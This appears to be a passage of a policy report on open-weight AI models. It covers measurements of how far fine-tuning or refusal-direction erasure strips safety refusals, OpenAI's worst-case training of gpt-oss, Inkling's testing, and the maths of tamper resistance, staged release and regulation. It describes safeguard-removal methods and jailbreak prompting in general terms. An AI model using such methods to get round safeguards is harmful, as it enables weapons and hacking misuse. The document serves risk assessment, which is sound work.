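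For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest model in the study, the biology figures before tampering were an accuracy of 0.85 and a compliance rate of 0.03:

$$E_{\text{before}} = 0.85 \times 0.03 \approx 0.03.$$

Dombrowski and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. Accuracy stayed at 0.85 and compliance rose to 0.80:

$$E_{\text{after}} = 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68.$$

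The gap is about 0.65. For the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, the same steps give $0.57 \times 0.02 \approx 0.01$ before fine-tuning and $0.57 \times 0.58 \approx 0.33$ after, a gap of 0.32. With their safeguards on, the two models look about equally safe. Fine-tuning taught neither model any biology, since accuracy didn't change, but it exposed much more existing capability in the larger one.

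The table applies the same arithmetic to more of the biology results, with the gaps calculated before rounding. The last column uses the toolkit's other removal method, which erases the direction in the activations that controls refusal.

| Model | Safeguards intact | After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples | Gap | After erasing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
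| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | no usable version |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. Both families follow this trend overall, but the gap is a poor guide to any single model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one only because it complied with 18% of the harmful requests before its safeguards were removed. The small Qwen model has almost no gap because it already complied with 75%. A gap near zero could mean that the safeguards are very hard to remove or that the model hardly had any. For a decision about publishing weights, the figure after removal matters more than the gap.

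The figure after removal also depends on how well the safeguards were removed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.73 when its refusal direction was erased, while the largest model, fifty times its size, reached only 0.68 with fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't produce a good version of the largest model by erasing its refusal direction, so 0.68 is probably well below what an attacker could reach. Any such measurement is a lower bound, because a better removal method might always get more out of the model.

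Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the models. Rescaling accuracy with $(a - 0.25)/0.75$, so that the 25% expected from guessing counts as zero, lowers the smallest Llama from 0.57 to 0.43 and the largest from 0.85 to 0.80. Their effective capabilities after fine-tuning become 0.25 and 0.64, which makes the larger model's about 2.6 times the smaller's, compared with 2.1 times without the correction. The corrected figures may still overstate the small model's ability, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions.

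Tampering reduced the models' usefulness in a way that the multiple-choice test did not detect. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the smallest Llama's grade from 0.80 to 0.58 but the largest Llama's only from 0.97 to 0.92, so an attacker who fine-tunes a bigger model loses less of its usefulness. Erasing the refusal direction barely changed the grades in the models where it worked.

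They also fine-tuned the models on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of which were explicit refusals of harmful requests. The largest Llama's compliance with the biological weapons questions still rose from 3% to 60%.

The product $a \times c$ assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless exam. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger if the model does worse on the dangerous questions. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* adds that the software offers only two ways of removing safeguards and that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do, which could make the scores too low. The toolkit is most useful as an easy first test, since it needs no new biology data and a developer can run it on the same model it is about to release.

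### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

The toolkit measures what a model can do once it stops refusing. A well-funded attacker could go further and train the model in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did in tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since a group that could would gain little from the release. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and OpenAI's own training methods, which are better than those most attackers would have.

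Besides training away the refusals, the team trained the model on public and internal biology questions while letting it search the web. Early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

A model with a web browser can look up the answers to a public test, so one of the four biology tests used material that wasn't online. Scientists with doctorates wrote procedures they had carried out themselves, changed one step in each and described what would go wrong. The test taker had to find the cause of the problem. The team kept 52 procedures, and 12 other experts answered one question on each to provide a human baseline.

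The trained model scored above the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats but below experts at finding errors in procedures, despite training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than a non-refusing version of o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other three tests.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. The study's abstract says gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which fits the results of OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

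OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reasoned that if gpt-oss at its most dangerous was no more capable than o3, it was below that level too. This reasoning holds only if the tests measure the kind of help that defines the level. The comparison also doesn't show how far below the level gpt-oss was. The margin may have been small, because OpenAI had just begun treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

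### Why the hacking results barely moved

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They tested it on the professional-level challenges, which they had held back from training, and on five simulated computer networks.

The training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. No model, including o3, broke into any of the networks without hints. Removing refusals and adding web browsing had helped most in biology but did nothing here, because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests and the model didn't try the browser 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, wasting time on slow commands or mishandling tools. OpenAI had already trained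 the model heavily on such skills before release.

An attacker might make up for a weak model by trying again and again. To estimate how far this could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to a formula for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts:

$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, $\alpha$ is 1. If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, $\alpha$ is smaller and extra attempts add less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.3. Four independent attempts give a 76% chance of success. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it takes 229 attempts to reach 75%.

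On the professional challenges, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate. Someone using their own computers to search public source code for flaws could make that many attempts. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders. An evaluator should report how success grows with the number of attempts, because a single score is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

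### What OpenAI's comparison may have missed

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. In the ICLR 2026 version of the study, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

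When rival models refused questions about biological threats, the team used jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling to get answers, but it didn't give them the biology training or tools it gave gpt-oss. The study therefore underestimates the rivals' maximum capabilities, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Correcting this error would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion about added risk.

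Other errors could have made gpt-oss itself look too safe. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their tools were simpler than those in some published research. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. These gaps matter more for judging whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms than for comparing it with rival models, on which the team spent even less effort. The team warns against relying on comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

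Test scores also don't directly measure how much a model would help someone cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's path to a ladder with some rungs already in place. An AI model matters to the extent that it supplies missing rungs. A virologist gains almost nothing from a correct answer about standard laboratory methods, while a novice might gain a lot and still be stuck at the next step, such as obtaining equipment. OpenAI's tests covered important steps one at a time, and none measured whether real novices with gpt-oss got further than those without it.

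These scores are now out of date. In August 2025, no model in the study could get into a simulated network unaided. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). Open-weight models have improved too. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 84.6%, according to the Inkling card. OpenAI's reassuring results therefore don't apply to a model released today, although a developer could repeat the procedure on one.

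### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, making it much larger than gpt-oss, and it accepts images and sound as well as text. To test Inkling and a smaller version, Thinking Machines Lab ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst the model could do.

The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, including whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered direct requests for harmful content, misuse of the model as an agent with tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The company mentions images and audio because a model might refuse a typed request but answer the same request in a recording.

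Each outside organisation tested a different subject. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Only the FAR.AI and Scale AI tests relate directly to what a malicious user could get from the weights. It helps that FAR.AI had already built software for measuring models with their safeguards removed.

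Thinking Machines Lab also tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, rather than treating a match with rival models as sufficient.

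The model card gives this conclusion but no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals. It reports that Inkling got 97.1% on a mathematics competition, but not how well the model answers questions about pathogens when it doesn't refuse. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether Inkling came far below its rivals or just level with them.

The choice of comparison models is also a problem. Thinking Machines found its internal results "in line with other open-weight models", and the models on its model card include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards Struppek and colleagues found almost useless. If a model is no worse than the available alternatives, that is a reasonable argument that releasing it adds little risk, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

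The card acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or worded indirectly. Thinking Machines recommends that companies add filters around the model, but an attacker can leave these out. Running the full model takes at least 2 terabytes of memory on data-centre chips, and a compressed version takes 600 gigabytes. Few people own such equipment, but an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could easily rent it.

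### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each describe training their own model to find the limit of its capabilities, but only OpenAI reports detailed results. The table compares their disclosures with Dombrowski and colleagues' findings from their July 2025 review of three other developers.

| Model and developer | Tests of the model as released | Tests with safeguards removed |
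|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, OpenAI, 2025 | Published with scores | Published with scores |
| Inkling, Thinking Machines, 2026 | Published with scores | Conclusion published, no scores in the model card |
| Llama, Meta, as of July 2025 | Says it tested weapons risks, without methods or results | None found |
| Qwen-2.5, Alibaba | Short test on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | None found |
| R1, DeepSeek, as of July 2025 | None found | None found |

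The last three rows are more than a year old, so they can't show what those companies do for their current models. But they do show how recently companies released some of the most widely used open-weight models without any published estimate of the most they could do without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by the same four researchers, found that companies across the industry rarely reported tests both with and without safeguards, and that their methods were too inconsistent to compare.

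Newer models don't always come with fuller documentation. In *Inkling* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, observed that the Inkling model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American companies. He added that the separate document on training data contains "almost nothing of interest".

This brevity matters most for safeguards that could still work after the weights are published. Inkling's card says that data curation may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", but not whether the company removed any dangerous biology data, or how much. The safety section mentions "mitigations" without naming them. OpenAI gave more detail about gpt-oss, for example that it had roughly halved several biology datasets. Casper and colleagues say that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing it used to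 do so, which makes it hard to tell why filtering succeeds in some models and fails in others.

Casper and colleagues checked ten reports and found training against tampering in none of them. It is also missing from OpenAI's study and the Inkling card. Wallace and colleagues expected developers to need such methods to keep releasing models safely as capabilities grew. Companies may hesitate to ship a defence because published ones have had weak results, particularly if it makes legitimate fine-tuning harder.

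Outsiders can fill some of the gap because the weights are public. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro without needing DeepSeek's cooperation, and Fasano and colleagues removed the safety restrictions from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and measured how often it complied. The Inkling card gives FORTRESS scores for several competing models, including 65.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 71.3% for GLM-5.2, but only for the models as released. Tests after publication come too late to affect the release, but companies that build on the model can still use the results as a warning, and the developer can use them as a better starting point for its next model.

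Developers may worry that publishing worst-case results would help attackers, but they can report how capable the model became, how much effort that took and which models they used for comparison without giving instructions for the attack. OpenAI reported its scores but described its malicious training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. Dombrowski and colleagues took a similar precaution by publishing their harmful questions without answers.

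## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer who has done this testing has estimates of how much harm people could do with the model once its safeguards are gone and how long the safeguards are likely to last. The potential harm determines how much the safeguards' durability matters.

### When the depth of safety training matters

Let $A_s$ be the harm that a release would add while the safeguards hold, $A_u$ the harm it would add without them, and $q$ the chance that somebody removes them and shares the result. The expected added harm is

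$$(1-q)\,A_s + q\,A_u.$$

Suppose, in invented units, that $A_s$ is 1 and that $A_u$ for a fairly weak model might be 2. If removal is certain, the expected harm is 2, and a safeguard that cut the chance of removal to half would lower it only to 1.5. A developer could publish this model with ordinary, shallow refusal training and add little expected harm compared with using the stronger safeguard. OpenAI and Thinking Machines argued roughly this way for gpt-oss and Inkling, after concluding that even versions without refusals added little to the existing danger.

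For a more dangerous model, $A_u$ might be 1,000. Cutting the chance of removal, $q$, to one half would then leave an expected harm of about 500, and the developer would have to cut $q$ to about 0.1% to bring the harm down to 2. The decision to release such a model depends almost entirely on tamper resistance. Training it to refuse even many tokens into an answer doesn't help unless that behavior also survives retraining.

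Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the formula represents removal as a single event. It still shows why the same safety training can be good enough for one model and nearly worthless for another. Deeper training is useful even on the weak model because it makes honest users less likely to accidentally break the refusals.

### One success among many attackers

A published safeguard has to withstand everyone who attacks it. Suppose that 200 groups have the skill and money to try, and that each has a 2% chance of removing the safeguards within a year. The chance that none succeeds is

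$$(1-0.02)^{200} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8%. Any particular group will probably fail, but at least one of them almost certainly won't. It can upload its modified copy, and then people with no technical skill have the same model. For a 95% chance that the safeguards last the year, each group's chance of success would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

The calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, but they read the same papers and use the same software, so a flaw that one group can exploit is probably open to the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguard has no flaw these groups could find, and a 50% chance that it has one that gives each group a 4% chance of success. Each group's average chance of success is still 2%, but the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 1.8% to about 50%. The developer still faces a 50% chance that the flaw exists, in which case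 at least one group will almost certainly succeed. Groups can also build on each other's partial results, which would raise the chance of success for all of them.

The safeguards are also more likely to be broken as time passes, since the weights stay public while attack methods improve. If each of the 200 groups had a 0.1% chance per month of breaking the safeguards, they would have an 82% chance of lasting one month, a 55% chance of lasting three and a 9% chance of lasting a year.

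### What defenders can do with a delay

Three months of protection may be worth having if defenders use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download something similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the preparation time is getting shorter.

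Defenders have made good use of such a period at least once. Fasano and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, the researchers found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. A safeguard that lasted another three months would have given defenders more time to fix these vulnerabilities.

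A delay helps less in biology than in software security. Software companies can release a patch within days, though many customers install it late or never. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Our position on open-weights models* that defending against a new virus would take years even in the best case. A few months of tamper resistance would hardly change that. Defenders also may not learn that a group has broken the safeguards, because the group may keep quiet.

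### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is all the harm that people could do with it. Its marginal risk is the harm that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that explains a dangerous procedure in detail has a high absolute risk, but publishing it has a low marginal risk if three other downloadable models explain the procedure equally well. Withholding it would then prevent little harm, and people would lose access to a useful model.

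The result of a risk assessment depends on what the model is compared with. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing it with existing tools and with proprietary models, and applying more scrutiny the more capable it is relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below them needs only simple checks. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but an open-weight model that only matches a closed one can still add a lot of risk, because the closed model's provider can monitor users and withdraw the model.

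Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models avoids that problem, but the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose that experts consider a score of 60 on some hacking test dangerous, that the best open-weight model scores 40, and that developers regard anything up to 3 points above the best existing model as negligible. If each new release scores 3 points more than the last, the seventh will score 61, which is above the dangerous level even though every developer considered its own increase negligible.

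Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, make a similar objection to OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss. They call the comparison with existing models a "moving target" that the company chooses without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

The baseline moved quickly in the summer of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, with hacking abilities like those of a closed model from February. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 then outperformed it on hacking. By mid-September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits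 in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

These were large steps, and an honest comparison should have revealed them. But once GLM-5.3 was public, the next developer with an equally capable model could truthfully report that releasing it would add almost nothing.

One remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed reference as well as with its current rivals. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increase in capability should change their threshold for release. But once another company has published a model beyond a fixed limit, a developer who respects the limit gives up the benefits of release without removing the danger. Marginal risk is the right measure for that developer's single decision, but a poor guide to how much total danger from open-weight models is acceptable. Only an agreement or rule that covers many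 developers can control that total.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework meant to provide such rules for open-weight models near the frontier. They adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the measures in that general framework rely on the developer being able to limit access or reverse a release. The adapted framework assesses risk along four dimensions.

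| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model, and who oversees it | The model can end up anywhere, including in critical systems, without oversight by the developer |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers and honest mistakes | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
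| Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes a particular harm possible | The relevant level is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders get the model too, and can adapt it |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, depending, for example, on whether companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the dimensions together, so the framework has no separate pass mark for each.

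Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for concern for open-weight models, partly because fine-tuning can increase a model's dangerous abilities after release. Suppose that a score of 60 on a test would be unacceptable and that a capable attacker could add 15 points. The developer should then be concerned if the model scores 45 as released. Tse and colleagues also want an extra margin because open-weight releases lack monitoring and account bans.

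Before release, developers should simulate the worst that others could do to the model. Tse and colleagues list methods including fine-tuning the model, changing its activations, editing its weights directly, compressing it and merging it with other models. Auditors need full access to the weights to run these tests. Developers should also retest the affected parts after a material change in the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

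The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, even uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions pose a broadly acceptable risk, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access limited to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

A model with shallow safeguards can still be rated green, because the rating requires it to be acceptable without any safeguards. Depth matters most in the yellow zone, where the remaining risk depends on whether the safety training would survive further training. Because current safeguards often don't survive it, Tse and colleagues want developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk than they would for a hosted model. They don't specify how much tamper resistance would move a model from yellow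 to green, and it is hard to see how they could, given the state of current defences.

Z.ai helped write this framework, which cites the company's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not place it in a zone. Because Z.ai published the full weights, the framework's standard would require the risk from uncensored copies to be broadly acceptable. But Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

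### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first offering it through a monitored service, then letting customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, then giving copies to vetted defenders, and finally publishing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab proposes to choose, at each stage, "the most open option the evidence supports". The company asks each time whether the model is safe, including without its guardrails, and whether the people and organisations that would have to cope with misuse are ready for it.

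Under this approach, a decision not to publish can be temporary, because a model that is too dangerous today may become acceptable once defenders have patched the systems it could attack. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, and that each expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. The stages of access have to progress quickly enough for defenders to use what they learn before the next generation of models arrives.

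Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects' code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

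Two weeks is enough to correct some of the worst flaws, but it is much shorter than the months defenders had with Mythos Preview. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished. A release stage protects people only if its results can stop the next stage, and fixing the date in advance makes that harder.

Intermediate forms of release also have weaknesses. A developer can let only approved users download the weights, but a single leak could make them available to anyone. If 500 approved users each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. Another option is to publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on the developer's servers, so that nobody else has a complete copy. Casper lists making such a split secure and efficient as an open research problem in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Users also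 couldn't run the whole model on their own machines.

### What laws and commitments require

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the models are openly licensed. None of these duties requires a minimum level of tamper resistance.

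Under the European rules, anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk also becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This could apply to a company that trains an open-weight model to be much better at hacking. The rule is unlikely to deter an anonymous person who uploads a copy with its refusals removed, since regulators would have to find that person first.

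In June 2026, a US executive order called for government testing of advanced AI models before release, and in August officials showed companies a framework for voluntary reviews. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them. The reviews therefore left out the models whose developers could not correct a mistake after release.

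The government also kept the framework private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics were concerned officials might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking President Trump to release the text. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the framework requires tests with the safeguards removed.

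### The dispute over open weights

The argument over these rules became very public in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft led the effort and 235 companies eventually signed, including Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his reply on 27 July.

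Neither side called for a ban. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Lawfare cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Because the claim isn't about a specific company, it doesn't directly contradict Amodei. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, computing or products that depend on open ones.

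The main disagreement is about what developers and governments may assume before they have evidence. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders who can examine a model will find and fix its weaknesses. They see a few closed models as single points of failure, and they want restrictions tied to demonstrated harms.

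Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, particularly in biology. He wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. The tests would determine whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research on training models in separate modules as promising. He adds that testing would have to be global and include China to work.

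Amodei has the stronger argument on the timing of evidence. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a company can withdraw a faulty product, but nobody can withdraw published weights. The letter also gives no criterion for when a model is too dangerous to publish. The signatories make a stronger case about the drawbacks of closed models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing a software team's security requests. An earlier column, *When guardrails go wrong*, makes the same point about the attack on Hugging Face and argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology".

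Those cases complicate the argument for deeper safeguards. If GLM-5.2 had come with strong refusals that nobody could remove, it might have been no more useful to Hugging Face than the closed models. Tamper-resistant safeguards preserve most of the value of open weights only when they block a narrow set of abilities that few honest users need.

Some people who work on safeguards also support openness. Casper, who has spent years trying to make open-weight models harder to misuse, says it is hard to overstate how much safety research depends on them. According to 4o4-AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who questioned the alarm over GLM-5.3, argues that attackers need computing power and software as well as the weights to use a model well. That is true of the largest models, but the costs are modest. AISI estimated that one long attempt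 on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on these models. They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They think a model will be harder to find than that equipment once companies have copied it, renamed it and built it into other products.

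They also write that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute". As a warning, they cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, attackers have already used open-weight models to commit serious crimes. The reports don't show that deeper safety training would have prevented the breaches, which depends on whether the attacker had to remove any safeguards. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards hardly worked against low-skill attackers.

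The chairmen's recommendations include building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, and sharing information about threats. An American open-weight model could reduce dependence on China, but an attacker could retrain it to remove its safeguards just as easily.

### When tamper resistance is used to justify a release

Better defences could make releases more dangerous if developers trust them too much. A company that would have kept a risky model on its own servers might publish it because a paper reports that the safeguards survived thousands of training updates. Outside testers have repeatedly found such results to be fragile, and by the time they do, the weights are public.

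The standard of proof is also very high for a model that would be seriously dangerous without safeguards. In the earlier example, the developer needed a 0.1% chance of removal, so with 200 independent groups, each group's chance of success would have to be about 1 in 200,000. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 1 in 200,000 would therefore take about 600,000 failed attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran 6,720 fine-tuning trials across all their models. Real attackers also choose their methods instead of drawing them at random, so even 600,000 failures would not rule out a clever new method succeeding.

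One reply to people who want certainty before weights are published is that no useful technology could provide it. A model with enough biological knowledge to help a vaccine laboratory will always have some potential for misuse. Closed models don't offer certainty either, since attackers can steal their weights or get past their filters. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance, and they want companies that publish weights to invest much more in it. They also propose shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models, so that the public doesn't have to rely on each developer's own claims about safety.

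Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different models. Demanding near-certainty makes no sense for a model whose uncensored copies would add little harm, and researchers, hospitals and small companies would lose a great deal because of it. The same demand is much more reasonable for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, because a single failure would do enormous, irreversible harm.

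Tamper resistance added after pretraining falls far short of that standard. Data filtering has done better. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, and adds that prevention alone can't be relied on once the weights are public. A developer whose model would be seriously dangerous without its refusals can still offer it as a hosted service, or train a version without the dangerous knowledge and repeat the measurements on that version before publishing it.
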